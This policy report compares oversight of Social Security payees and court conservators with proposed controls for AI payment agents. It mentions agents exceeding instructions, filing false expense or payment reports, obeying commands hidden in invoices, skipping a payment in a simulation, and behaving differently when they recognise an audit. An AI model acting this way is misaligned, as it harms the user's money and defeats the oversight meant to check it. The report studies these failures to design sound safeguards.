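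Under the 2017 model law, a conservator needs a judge's permission each time they want to make a gift of more than trivial value or to sell or mortgage the owner's home. State laws differ, and some also restrict loans. A home sale is hard to undo, and gifts and loans are easy ways to move money to the manager's own family. The National Research Council described a case in which a daughter was payee for her father, who received a lump sum of $70,687. She reported that he had given her at least $40,000 of it to pay her debts and buy a house, and had given other relatives another $17,000. The Council called this "patently a case of misuse". If gifts had required approval, she would have had to request it before the money was given away.

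Courts also commonly review conservators' fees, though a judge approved many of Parks's false bills. SSA allows fees only for organisations it has approved and for guardians with a court's permission. In 2007 its staff instructions let guardians take court-ordered fees from benefits if the beneficiary's personal needs came first and the fees would not use up the money. The National Research Council argued that allowing even these fees conflicted with what Congress had intended.

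### Turning permission into a mandate

FINRA's 2025 warning covered agents that exceed the user's actual or intended authority. A mandate can state the actual authority precisely, including which companies the agent may pay and how often, but intentions are harder to write down. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), a FINRA executive points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A bookkeeper would realise that permission to pay for roof repairs does not cover paying for the same roof twice in a month.

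In its latest report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA gives more specific advice to brokers that use agents themselves. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests that brokers give agents narrow access, keep them out of trading and payment systems, log what the agents do and decide who can shut them down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

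The retired woman's agent needs access to payments to pay her bills, so its access has to be limited in some other way. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the general aim "bounded autonomy", which means letting agents do as much as an owner can safely delegate and no more. Gong adds that an agent may rely on other companies' models, data and wallets, so every financially important step has to stay within the mandate.

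It matters who enforces the limits. An agent could ignore a written instruction to pay no more than $900, as the Meta researcher's agent ignored her instruction about deleting emails. A bank can refuse the payment, but only if it knows about the limit. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so the bank cannot tell the two apart or refuse a request that goes beyond what the user allowed. They want banks and shops to be able to check who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the agent may do. They also favour permissions that last for one task and that the user can withdraw immediately.

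### How payment protocols record a mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, turns the user's permission into digitally signed records, which Google calls mandates. The signature lets a shop or bank check who approved the record and whether anyone has altered it.

If the user is there to approve the purchase, the shop prepares a "cart mandate" with the exact goods and price, and she signs it. If she will be away, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand that describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent may then buy when it finds an offer that fits. A separate "payment mandate" shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

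Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to the agent. The user can set spending limits and can cancel the token without replacing her card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also has agents sign their requests to shops, which helps a shop tell an approved agent from a malicious bot.

Under these schemes, a valid signature does not prove that the woman owes the money, that the price is fair or that the goods will arrive. It also does not show whether the agent ignored a cheaper seller or whether its provider earned a commission. If she signs an intent mandate for "household repairs under $1,000", the agent has to decide whether a roofer's invoice fits, and a convincing fake invoice would fit too. Card tokens offer no protection when the agent pays by bank transfer, as it did with the roofer.

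### Limits for the retired woman

Suppose the woman moves $50,000 of her $60,000 into a savings account that her agent cannot reach. She is a capable adult, so no judge needs to be involved, but she asks the bank to wait two days before processing any withdrawal. The other $10,000 stays in the account that receives her income and pays her bills. The agent may pay only eight listed companies, at account numbers the bank has stored, and needs her approval for any payment above $900. The bank enforces these limits, and only she can change the list.

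The $10,000 would cover more than four months of bills if her income stopped. It is also roughly the most the agent could lose in one disaster. By saving $300 a month, she could replace it in under three years. Her surplus will build up in the bill account, so she should move it to savings from time to time.

The approval limit gives less protection than it seems to. The false roof invoice was for exactly $900, so it would not have needed her approval, and neither would eleven payments of $900, which add up to $9,900. The list of companies blocks the payment to the roofer. It has to contain account numbers as well as names, because a fraudster can pose as the electricity company and send the agent new bank details.

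The limits deal unevenly with the five kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | What the limits stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A large payment to the wrong person | Paying a $150 electricity bill twice |
| Exceeding the mandate | Paying a company that is not on the list | Agreeing to a two-year contract with a listed phone company |
| Deception by outsiders | The false roof invoice, or a hidden command to pay a stranger | An inflated bill from a listed company |
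| Favouring a seller or the provider | Moving her to an unlisted supplier that pays commission | Choosing a listed company's more expensive tariff, or running up the provider's own charges |
| False reporting | Nothing | Telling her that it paid a bill when it did not |

The $300 a month in duplicate and inflated bills would therefore continue, as long as the money went to listed companies. She could reduce the loss by allowing one payment per bill and capping each company at 10% above its usual charge. On $2,100 of monthly bills, that would limit overpayments to $210 a month, or $2,520 a year instead of $3,600. The caps would sometimes block a genuine bill, such as a high heating bill in a cold January, and she would have to approve it herself or risk a late fee.

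Her approval also protects her only if the information she gets is accurate. If the agent has accepted a false invoice, its summary will probably make the payment sound reasonable. The approval request should come from the bank and show the original invoice, the recipient's account and the last few payments to the same company. Even then, a fraudster could phone her and persuade her to add a new name to the list.

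## Requiring records that can be checked

The retired woman's bank can refuse to pay a stranger, but no payment limit stops her agent from reporting that it paid a bill when it did not. To catch a false report, she needs a record of the same payment from someone other than the agent. SSA and the Minnesota courts both require managers to report once a year, but only the courts collect enough detail to compare the report with bank records.

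### SSA's annual form

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) yearly reports from payees go back to a class action in the 1980s. The financial part of SSA's *Form SSA-623 Representative Payee Report (Adult)* (2008) has only three totals: food and housing, personal items, and unspent benefits. Dental care and cameras both count as personal items, so the total doesn't show whether $600 went to one or the other.

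The questions have changed little since then. The Social Security Administration's *Form SSA-6233-BK* (2024), a version for payees who also hold certain back payments for disabled children, still has a single box for food and housing, marked "No cents".

SSA also gives payees the total their answers should add up to. According to *The Representative Payee Accounting Report Forms* (Social Security Administration, 2025), a contractor prints it on each form, and payees who use the older of two online systems must enter it to get access. A payee who received $2,400 a month would see $28,800 on his form. He could report $20,000 for food and housing, $6,000 for personal items, and $2,800 saved without ever opening a bank statement.

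Staff then check the sum and, under the Social Security Administration's *How To Evaluate Payee Responses About Use of Benefits* (2023), approve the figures if they add up to at least 90% of the total. In SSA's example, someone who received $7,550 on behalf of their spouse accounted for $7,420, which is above the threshold of $6,795. SSA allows the margin because the total it prints may not be exact. For the payee with $28,800, the margin is $2,880 a year, or $240 a month. A payee who stole money could pass the check even without this margin by entering larger numbers.

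The Social Security Administration tells payees to keep bank statements and receipts for two years after filing, but not to send them in unless it asks.

In 2007 the National Research Council called this process an "empty threat". Payees could easily learn that any plausible set of figures would be accepted without follow-up. In the council's survey, payees took an average of 15 minutes to complete the form and 81% found it easy, although a third of them kept no financial records. One payee told interviewers that she kept track of the balance "in her head". SSA had no penalty for failing to keep records, and it stored the forms only as images, so nobody could search the figures for odd patterns. SSA's inspector general had already complained of "limited results" in *Monitoring Representative Payee Performance* (1997).

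The lawyers and professional guardians the Council interviewed kept much better records, at least in states where courts examined those records. Many had office staff to do the bookkeeping, which few relatives have, but they also knew that a court would look at the results.

The Council suggested leaving the printed total off the form so that payees would have to consult their own records. SSA's contractor was still printing the total in 2025.

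### Minnesota's transaction records

Minnesota's courts once had similar problems. Boyko's *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* describes how staff in some counties checked receipts, while others only ran the figures through an adding machine to see whether the totals matched. Some counties let conservators skip the report if the estate was worth less than $3,000, or even $10,000.

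After the Hauge thefts, the probate court in Ramsey County built an online system in which conservators entered every transaction. The state required new conservators to use it starting in August 2010 and replaced it with a better program, MyMNConservator, in 2014. The software does the arithmetic, which leaves court staff more time to ask whether a purchase made sense for the owner. Conservators who struggle with computers can have a bookkeeper or lawyer enter the transactions for them.

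A detailed report allows reconciliation, which means matching the manager's entries line by line against records that someone else made. When Minnesota's auditors examine an account, the conservator has to supply bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices and receipts. In years without an audit, staff compare the report with the financial statements.

The National Center for State Courts' *Accounting Protocol*, a checklist for court reviewers, adds some simple tests. Reviewers check that the opening balance equals last year's closing balance, that the conservator has not resubmitted last year's report, and that no income or property has disappeared without explanation. If they find a mistake, they send the report back instead of correcting it themselves, which keeps the conservator's original figures on file in case the mistake turns out to be deliberate.

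Some supporting documents are much better evidence than others. Minnesota's auditors have found receipts and invoices that conservators made themselves, including an invoice for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. They have also found investment accounts that conservators left out of their reports. A court cannot reconcile an account it does not know about, so reviewers compare the opening inventory with the property listed in the original petition.

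Conservators also make mistakes when they type in a year of spending by hand. Boyko and colleagues found missing data and inconsistent categories, with different conservators filing the same kind of expense under different headings. An AI agent could copy the amounts automatically, though it might still put them in the wrong category.

Other courts found the system hard to copy. New Mexico, Iowa, Indiana, Texas and Clark County in Nevada took part in a project to introduce a similar system, but the project did not deliver the technology it had planned. Iowa's courts used Linux, but Minnesota's program needed Microsoft software. New Mexico ran short of money when its oil and gas revenue fell. Clark County did not require conservators to use a standard form, so staff had difficulty following income and spending from one report to the next. AI providers could create the same difficulty if each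 invents its own record format, so agreeing on a format early would be cheaper.

### Managers who never report

Neither design helps if the manager sends nothing. A 2018 law exempted spouses and most parents from SSA's annual report, although the Congressional Research Service says exempt payees should still keep records and provide them on request. Parents who mostly live apart from the child still have to report. Mothers of young children were the largest group of known misusers in the Council's 2007 research, but they were also more than half of all payees. If the report form was as useless as the Council thought, the exemption removed little oversight.

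In fiscal 2024 SSA sent 2,185,487 initial requests for a report, less than half its number of payees. It counted 178,708 non-responders and reported a rate of 6.6%. It calculated that rate from all mailings, including second requests to people who ignored the first. As a share of initial requests, the rate was 8.2%.

SSA's rules require a face-to-face interview with a payee who ignores both requests for the report. But the agency's 2026 *Supporting Statement for Form SSA-624-F5* estimates only 6,751 of these evaluations a year, including those done for other reasons, such as a change in who looks after a child. That is about one for every 26 non-responders, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different years. Some non-responders may not need an interview, because the payee sends the report after a phone call or the beneficiary has died, but such cases would have to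 make up about 96% of non-responders to explain the whole gap.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) can't easily force a payee to complete the annual accounting report. Its *Payee Fails To Complete Annual Accounting Report* (2025) forbids staff to suspend benefits just to get the payee's attention, since the beneficiary would go without money because the payee didn't respond. Staff can instead look for a new payee or, in many cases, pay the beneficiary directly. The Council found that failure to report was a useful sign of possible misuse, but about 7% of payees in its survey did not know that the report was compulsory.

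A court can't notice a missing report if it doesn't know that the case is open. In Texas, state reviewers found that 41% of the guardianship cases they examined lacked required reports. In 3,390 cases, the person under guardianship had died without the court knowing. By 2019 the reviewers had examined 30,416 files in 38 of the state's 254 counties and recommended closing 18,819 of them, or 62%.

New Mexico reviewed more than 24,000 closed files to find cases that should still have been open. The courts also created a separate status for cases that need continuing supervision, so that their computers could track when each report was due. From July 2019, the courts could charge conservators $25 a day for late reports.

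No one keeps an equivalent list of AI payment agents. Banks have discovered some agents only after customers shared their passwords, and the retired woman may forget an agent she tried once and never disconnected. Her bank is in the best position to keep the list, with an expiry date for each permission. Indiana has an online register where banks and hospitals can check whether someone has a guardian and who the guardian is. A public register of people who use AI agents would be too useful to fraudsters, so the bank should show its list only to the customer.

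A provider's software could notice a missing report within hours. Cutting off the agent immediately would raise the same difficulty SSA has with benefits, because the woman's home insurance might lapse while she sorted out the problem. It would be safer to let the usual payments to her eight listed companies continue and block anything new.

### Three records of the same payment

Suppose the agent pays her $150 electricity bill. There may then be three records of the payment, and they are different kinds of evidence.

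The agent may write its own log, with an entry such as "Paid electricity, $150". The model writes these entries the same way it writes its other answers, so it can leave something out or make something up. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the agents that filed incorrect expense reports did one or the other. The nearest human equivalent is a conservator's own summary of the year.

The provider can keep a log that the model does not write. Ordinary software around the model records each command as the model issues it, including the amount and the recipient's account number, and then records the reply. If the provider has built the system properly, the agent cannot edit this log. The provider could still edit it, and has a reason to if it might have to repay the person whose money the agent manages.

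The bank's record shows the amount, the date and the account that received the money. The bank keeps this record for its own purposes and usually gains nothing by misreporting a payment to an electricity company. The bank does not know whether its customer owed the money or what she had told the agent to do.

An agent's own explanation of a payment cannot serve as the record either, because the model generates it the same way it generates its log and can get the reason wrong or make one up.

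Providers can make their logs harder to alter. In one common method, a program calculates a short digital fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The provider could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to the bank or the user. These checks can show whether someone changed the log later, but not whether an entry was true when the software recorded it.

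The bank's record is independent only if it comes straight from the bank. VA asked Ayudando for bank statements and received Moore's forgeries. A provider that displays the bank balance in its own app could also falsify it, though it has less reason to lie than Moore did. The large banks that refuse to let outside agents move money still let authorised services read balances. A separate checking service could use similar access to collect the woman's transactions without being able to spend her money.

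### Reconciling one month

At the end of January, the agent reports that it paid $2,100 in bills, but the bank's record shows $2,340. The woman has not yet set caps on individual companies.

| Company | Agent's report | Bank's record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | $150 | $300 | $150 |
| Phone company | $150 | $240 | $90 |
| Six other companies | $1,800 | $1,800 | $0 |
| Total | $2,100 | $2,340 | $240 |

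Her balance gives no warning here either, because it still rises over the month, by $60 instead of $300.

A simple program could do this comparison every day. It would need to allow for delays, since a payment the agent sends on 31 January may not appear in the bank's record until February. Otherwise it would raise a false alarm nearly every month, and she would soon stop reading its alerts.

The table isolates the $240 but does not show what caused it. The bank's record shows two $150 payments to the electricity company, two weeks apart. The provider's log shows two payment commands, and just before the second, the agent read a reminder email that it apparently mistook for a new bill. The electricity company's bill confirms that she owed $150 once, so she can ask for the other $150 back or leave it as credit towards February.

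Reconciliation would have missed the fake roofer. If the agent pays a false invoice for $900 and reports it correctly, both records show $900. The records would also match if the bill were inflated. To catch either fraud, someone has to compare the payment with a third record, such as a quote from the roofer or a bill downloaded from the company's website, and check that the work was done. The clothes that Parks claimed to have bought for Weinstock needed the same check.

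### When each company has part of the evidence

The phone payment is harder to sort out. The phone company did bill her for $240, so the agent paid the right amount, but it entered her usual $150 in its report. The bill had risen because the agent had moved her to a more expensive contract, even though she had told it to compare prices but not to switch.

Each company's record of the switch is accurate, but nothing in the records connects the new contract to the task she gave the agent. The same was true when an agent bought a shirt against its user's instructions.

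Luitel explains how this can happen. The user may have approved the agent's access to her account weeks earlier, and the agent receives a digital token as proof. The token still works today, even if she has only told the agent to look, because the phone company never sees that instruction.

Luitel proposes sending evidence of the woman's instruction with the agent's request. The provider turns the instruction into a rule that other companies' computers can read, in this case "compare prices, no new contract", and she approves the wording before the agent starts. The provider then signs a record that ties the rule to her account, the particular agent and a reference number for this one task. The agent sends the number and the signed record with its request. The phone company checks the rule and refuses the switch. All the companies involved store the same number, so an investigator could later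 combine their records.

Google's AP2 covers some of this but does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. Senator Warner's bill would require agents to keep records without expressly requiring a chain linking them across companies. The scheme also needs the phone company's cooperation. Large shops and card networks may adopt it fairly soon, but a small water company could take many years. Until then, the woman's best evidence against the new contract is her instruction in the provider's log, and she depends on the provider to produce it.

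### What the record should contain

Before the agent makes any payments, the record should list every account it can reach and the opening balance of each, as a conservator's inventory does. Each payment then needs an entry with these fields:

- a reference number for the task, which the provider, the bank and the company receiving the money all store
- her original instruction, the mandate in force and its expiry date
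- the name of the provider and the version of the model
- a copy of the bill, with the amount due and the period it covers
- the amount, date, recipient's account number and the bank's own transaction number
- the result of the check against the mandate
- any approval she gave, and what she saw on the screen when she gave it
- any commission or usage fee that the provider earned from the task
- any later refund or correction, as a new entry that leaves the old one in place

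The record should include the billing period so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent paid January's electricity bill twice or paid for January and February. It should include the model version because a run of errors may begin on the day the version changed. It should also include payments that the bank or provider blocked. Three blocked attempts to pay a stranger would be a good reason to review everything else the agent did that day.

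### The cost to privacy

The bills alone in this record could show which clinic the retired woman visits, what medicine she takes and when she is away from home. A conservator in Minnesota has to give a court that much detail because the owner of the money cannot check the spending. The retired woman can check the spending herself, so she should decide who else sees the record.

In a more radical proposal, the Council hoped that payees would use debit cards linked to bank accounts, so that SSA could replace the annual form with monthly bank statements. SSA's inspector general had suggested payment cards in 2002, partly because the agency could review spending as often as weekly and block purchases from certain sellers. SSA declined to test them. Statements would be far better evidence than three totals on a form, but they would give a government agency a list of what millions of children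 and disabled people buy.

A checking service needs only the amount, date and recipient of each payment to produce the reconciliation table above. It could then open the bills where the figures disagree, which in January would mean bills from two of the eight companies. Because matching figures can hide a false invoice, it should also open any bill from a new company and a few others at random.

Luitel warns that companies can use even a random reference number to connect a person's activities across different services, so each number should be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task. The woman's own copy of the record can include all the numbers, since she may need to follow a problem over many months.

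The Social Security Administration's *Using Funds and Keeping Records* requires payees to keep their records for at least two years plus the current year. That would be a reasonable default for AI agents too, because a loss of a few dollars a month can take a long time to notice. But a hacker who broke into the provider's system could then read more than two years of the user's bills.

Warner's draft lets users tell an agent to delete its records. A capable adult should have that right, even though she may destroy evidence she later needs. But the agent should not be able to delete the records until she confirms the request separately with the provider. Otherwise, a command hidden in an invoice could make the agent pay a fraudster and then erase the log. The bank would still have a record of the payment, but not of the invoice that caused it.

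## Auditing the accounts and paying for audits

A complete record of payments protects the retired woman only if somebody examines it. Boyko and colleagues use "audit" only for an examination in which a trained auditor reconciles the manager's account with bank statements, invoices and other outside documents. A review is quicker and less thorough. Minnesota relies mainly on full audits to oversee conservators, while New Mexico reviews every account but audits very few.

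### A Minnesota audit from start to finish

Suppose the retired woman develops dementia and a Minnesota court appoints her niece as conservator. After a year the niece files her first account online, and the software sends it to the Conservator Account Auditing Program, a statewide team the courts launched in 2012. The team audits every conservator's first account. Boyko, its first manager, told the Senate committee that an early audit shows new conservators the standard they have to meet.

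The niece manages $60,000, so she can expect another audit every four years. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *New program will increase audit frequency for conservator-managed accounts* (2018) set the threshold for these repeat audits at $10,000, and the branch still uses that figure. A separate team reviews smaller accounts after their first year and larger ones in the years between audits. Before the change, the auditors usually left out accounts of $3,000 or less, even in their first year. Court staff, reviewers and judges can also refer any account that worries them to the auditors, who deal with referrals first.

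The auditor asks the niece for her bank statements, tax returns and other supporting documents, reconciles them with her account, and can also look up earlier accounts and vehicle records. The auditor then decides whether the spending suited the owner's circumstances. A weekly restaurant bill may be reasonable for a woman who eats out with friends, but not for a man who cannot leave his nursing home.

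An average audit takes about eight hours, but the time can range from one hour for a tidy account to more than 40 for a very complicated one. The auditor then files a graded report with the court and sends the niece a copy. If the judge holds a hearing, the auditor may testify, and a court-appointed lawyer may represent the owner. The judge can approve the account, demand more documents, remove the conservator or order repayment. Judges made little use of the reports at first, but the auditors later noticed that judges were starting to use them more.

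A report by the Conservator Account Auditing Program (2024) on one first-year account shows how detailed an audit can be. The conservator, an organisation, had submitted the account more than five months late. The auditor confirmed the closing balance of $9,263.34, but found that the account left out a spending card with $19.63 on it and that the conservator had no statements for two debts. A late insurance payment had also cost the owner a $45 fee, and the auditor advised the judge to consider whether the conservator should repay it. The report came out in September 2024, 14 months after the end of the year it covered, which is much too late to stop a theft.

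### The audit grades

The auditors give each account a level from 1 to 4. Boyko reported the results for January to October 2016:

| Level | What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No problems | 17% |
| 2 | Minor mistakes, such as expenses in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several accounting problems, such as missing income or a wrong balance, but no sign of loss or misuse | 23% |
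| 4 | Possible loss, commingling, loans from the owner, or spending that lacked court approval or did not serve the owner | 12% |

So 88% of the audits raised no concern about loss or misuse, although only 17% found nothing to correct.

The level 4 cases varied widely. An elderly man in a nursing home had charges on his accounts from nail salons and women's clothing shops. A conservator bought a Ford pickup with expensive accessories for a nursing home resident who had no driving licence. Unqualified relatives did household repairs without permits and billed at professional rates. Some conservators forged receipts to make their own purchases look like the owner's. Others paid money back after receiving the letter announcing the audit.

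The 12% is not a rate of theft, because a daughter who borrowed from her father and fully intended to repay him could also get a level 4. The team also concentrated on new conservators and on cases that court staff had referred, so the accounts were not a random sample. In two other batches of audits from 2014 to 2017, Boyko and colleagues put the level 4 share at about 8%. Minnesota has since changed which accounts it audits, so the share may be different now.

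A good grade also doesn't show that the owner is well looked after. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) found that the state's courts took a "largely reactive approach" to overseeing guardians, who make decisions about care.

In 2017 the auditors added a level 5 for conservators who do not provide documents or cooperate with the audit. Without that level, a conservator who was stealing might have got a better grade by sending nothing than by sending forged receipts. An AI provider that withheld its logs should get the equivalent of a level 5, even if every payment in the bank's record looked normal.

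### More accounts than auditors

In 2015 about 135 new audits arrived each month and the team could finish 100, so the backlog would grow by about 420 a year. The team had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time auditors, so each finished about 15 a month. It asked for two more people, who would have added about 31 audits a month and nearly closed the gap. By late 2016 it had seven full-time and three part-time auditors, enough for roughly 130 audits a month at the same pace.

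The team also found ways to speed up audits, which had taken about ten hours each in the early days. One employee began collecting all the documents before an auditor started, and the team wrote standard wording for common recommendations. In 2015 two auditors spent two months on professional conservators' cases, visiting the conservators' offices to examine several clients' accounts at once.

None of this would make it practical to audit every user of a popular AI agent by hand. At Minnesota's pace, auditing a million users once a year would take about 5,400 auditors.

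### What a payee review costs

Under the 2018 law, SSA must give at least $25 million a year to Protection and Advocacy agencies, the state-level disability rights organisations that review payees for it. They did 4,018 reviews in fiscal 2024, or about $6,200 per review.

That figure is rough. The $25 million is a minimum, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Representative Payee Reviews and Educational Visits* (2024) shows that the grants had reached $26.45 million by their fourth year. The grants also pay for visits to teach fee-charging organisations their duties, but the figure leaves out SSA staff time and the extra 4% that SSA pays a national association to train and support the agencies. Reviews also vary in size, since a payee may be a neighbour helping one person or an institution with hundreds of residents. In fiscal 2021, during the pandemic, the agencies finished only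 3,007 reviews and visits, and the same calculation gives about $8,300 each.

A $6,200 review of a payee with one beneficiary costs more than half as much as the average beneficiary receives in a year.

Whether reviews recover more money than they cost is a poor test of their value. Thieves have often spent the money by the time anyone catches them, as Harris had. Reviews may also deter theft, and nobody can measure how much money that saves. If a reviewer had found Weston's victims in a locked room, the visit would have been worth far more than any benefits it recovered. An agency that had to recover as much as it spent on reviews would probably concentrate on the largest accounts and neglect poor beneficiaries.

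Published totals can also be misleading. In Florida, the Palm Beach County Clerk's inspector general reported $515,305 in "financial impacts" for fiscal 2025. Most of this was questionable or unverifiable spending and misreported assets in guardianship cases, so the total doesn't show how much money went back to the owners.

A review achieves little if nobody acts on it. SSA's inspector general examined 30 reviews that had found problems. In 16 of them, the agency or SSA, or both, had failed to take or document the required action. One payee had moved a beneficiary's money into its own operating account, and there was no evidence that SSA followed up.

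### New Mexico's auditor outside the courts

Minnesota's auditors work for the court system, and an audit that exposes a bad conservator may also embarrass the judge who appointed him. In 2018, the year after Ayudando closed, an analysis of New Mexico's guardianship bill recommended that an executive agency do the checking "to prevent a potential conflict of interest for the judicial branch". The job went to the State Auditor, an elected official whose office mainly audits public bodies.

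The first year went badly, according to the New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Pilot Project Report of Guardians and Conservators*. Judges referred only four cases, so the auditor's staff widened the search to 340 conservatorships. They wrote 43 letters warning judges about particular accounts and got replies in 11 cases.

Since July 2021, New Mexico law has required courts to forward every conservator's report to the State Auditor within five business days (Counsel Stack, *New Mexico § 45-5-409 (Annual report and account; audits)*). The State Auditor then has 15 business days to decide whether to do a full audit and another 90 days to complete it. The office can subpoena records from banks and testify about its findings.

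The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conservatorship proceedings; professional conservators* (2022) also requires professional conservators to file statements from banks or other financial institutions to support their reports. If the State Auditor has to subpoena records, the professional conservator pays and may not charge the owner. The power to get records directly from the bank is the better protection against forgery, because the filed statements still go through the conservator, as Ayudando's went through Moore. The court seals the statements, and even the owner needs a court order to see them, but a capable adult with an AI agent should be able to see everything the auditor sees.

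New Mexico's checks are independent but mostly shallow. In fiscal 2025 the New Mexico Office of the State Auditor reviewed 1,363 reports and did four full audits, about one for every 340 reviews, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). Minnesota's team could already finish 1,200 audits a year in 2015. New Mexico had seven people for this work in late 2022, according to the office's *2019‐2022 Term Report* (2022), and the office as a whole has trouble matching private-sector wages. The State Auditor also has no power over the judge, who still decides what happens to the conservator.

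### What software can check

Software could do most of the routine auditing of the retired woman's AI agent. Besides the daily reconciliation with the bank's record, it could look for bills paid twice and compare each payment with her mandate. She has so few bills that it could check every payment instead of a sample.

A rule for whether spending makes sense is harder to write. A charge from a nail salon was suspicious for the man in the nursing home but would be normal for many other people. Software can't easily tell whether a roof needed repairs or whether a more expensive phone contract was worth the money. A language model could assess such cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. New Mexico's State Auditor has begun using AI tools in its report reviews. But the checking model should be different from the one that runs the agent, because Anthropic found that its AI shopkeeper and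 AI manager shared many blind spots.

As long as the retired woman is capable, she should make most of these judgments herself. A human auditor's time would be better spent on what she cannot see, such as whether the provider's log is complete or whether commissions influence the agent's choices. An auditor can also notice when thousands of users have each lost a few dollars in the same way.

When Minnesota's auditors find a problem with a conservator who has several clients, they can examine a sample of that person's other cases, including those in other counties. If an AI provider's auditor found that an agent had mistaken a reminder email for a new bill, the auditor could search every user's records for the same mistake.

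### Auditing an agent that may recognise a test

An auditor can examine payments the agent has already made or test it with new tasks. Past payments are better evidence of how it normally behaves. In Minnesota, the niece gets her audit letter after the year has ended, when she can no longer change how she spent the money and can only explain it, repay it or forge records. An AI agent would be in a similar position if the auditor selected from its real payments after they were made, and it could not alter the bank's record of them.

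If an auditor checks 300 payments picked at random from all of a provider's users and finds no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong. A user with 15 bills a month could still have nearly two bad payments a year. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 payments and find no errors.

Past payments show only how the agent handled the problems that came up, and few users will have received a convincing fake invoice. The auditor has to create some, and the agent may realise that they are part of a test. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. An agent that recognised an audit might instead behave unusually well, and the auditor would then approve a system that did worse with real money.

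One solution is to hide the tests among real bills, much as GAO used invented people to apply to become guardians. With the electricity company's permission, the auditor could send volunteers' agents a second $150 bill that directs payment to an account the auditor controls, and return the money if an agent paid. The provider should not know who the volunteers are, because it could give them a better model than everyone else. The auditor could also test agents with the same bill in a laboratory. If they rejected it 99% of the time there but only 80% of the time in real accounts, the laboratory results would be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

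Hidden tests are also limited to small sums. An auditor can reasonably risk $150 of a volunteer's money for a few days, but not the whole $60,000. Large losses would still have to be tested in simulations, and for those losses the bank's payment limits would matter more than the audit.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

If a provider can choose, pay and dismiss its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A government agency could do the audits instead, but it would struggle to hire people with AI expertise. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, where the pay is far better.

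New Mexico has a sensible compromise for auditing public bodies such as towns. They may hire a private accounting firm, but only from the State Auditor's approved list, which had 57 firms in fiscal 2025. The State Auditor also approves the contract, and the office reviews each report three times. A regulator could do the same for AI providers, or go further and assign each provider a firm. The provider should pay for the audit, as New Mexico's professional conservators pay for subpoenas. It would probably pass the cost on to its users, but for a provider with a million users, even a $2 million audit would come to $2 each.

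The auditor should sell nothing else to the provider and should get bank records directly from the banks, with users' permission. The results should be public, at least in summary and without users' details. Minnesota's audit reports are public. By contrast, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new AI models.

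A government auditor may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. New Mexico's State Auditor has more protection from this kind of pressure because voters elect the auditor.

### The White House commitments of December 2026

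On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that missing a date carries no penalty.

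These audits might help the retired woman indirectly. If an auditor found that a model readily followed commands hidden in invoices, its developer could fix the problem for every agent that uses the model. But the commitments concern model safety and, as reported, don't require anyone to reconcile users' payments or look for hidden commissions. The companies also hire the auditors, so the auditors may have a reason to be lenient.

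The commitments also apply only to the six companies that signed. Robinhood's ready-made agents run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so an outside auditor may soon examine those models. But Robinhood did not sign, and it decides what the agents can do with a customer's money, what they record and how much they cost to run.

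## Deciding which accounts to examine

The auditors of a popular AI agent could not examine every account by hand. SSA has had the same problem with its payees for decades. It has relied on complaints, random samples and a statistical model, and the amount of misuse it found has depended heavily on the method. Estimates of misuse range from one payee in 10,000 to one in five, although the higher figure comes from a small group that researchers chose because it showed warning signs.

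### Misuse in SSA's own records

In 2001 Fritz Streckewald, an SSA official, told Congress that payees misused funds in less than 0.01% of cases. At that rate, at most about 540 of the 5.4 million payees in the programme when the National Research Council studied it would have been misusing money. SSA's records gave a similar figure, but they covered only misuse that staff had discovered and recorded.

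Staff had little reason to spend hours documenting a case, and many believed that the inspector general would not pursue one below a certain sum, most often $20,000. In a sample of recorded cases that the Council reviewed, the median amount was $2,442 and the largest was $45,000.

The definition also kept the figure low. A payee who keeps collecting benefits for a man in jail is misusing them if she spends them on herself, but if she saves them for him, it is an overpayment. Staff were more comfortable recording overpayments. The Council's survey also found nine payees who did not know where their beneficiary was. From these nine, the Council estimated that SSA was sending nearly $54 million a year to such payees. Some of them were probably misusing the money, but nobody knew how many.

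Many misuse allegations never reach a conclusion. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reviewed allegations from October 2017 to September 2020 and estimated that SSA had failed to investigate 12,050 of 14,877 pending allegations properly or on time.

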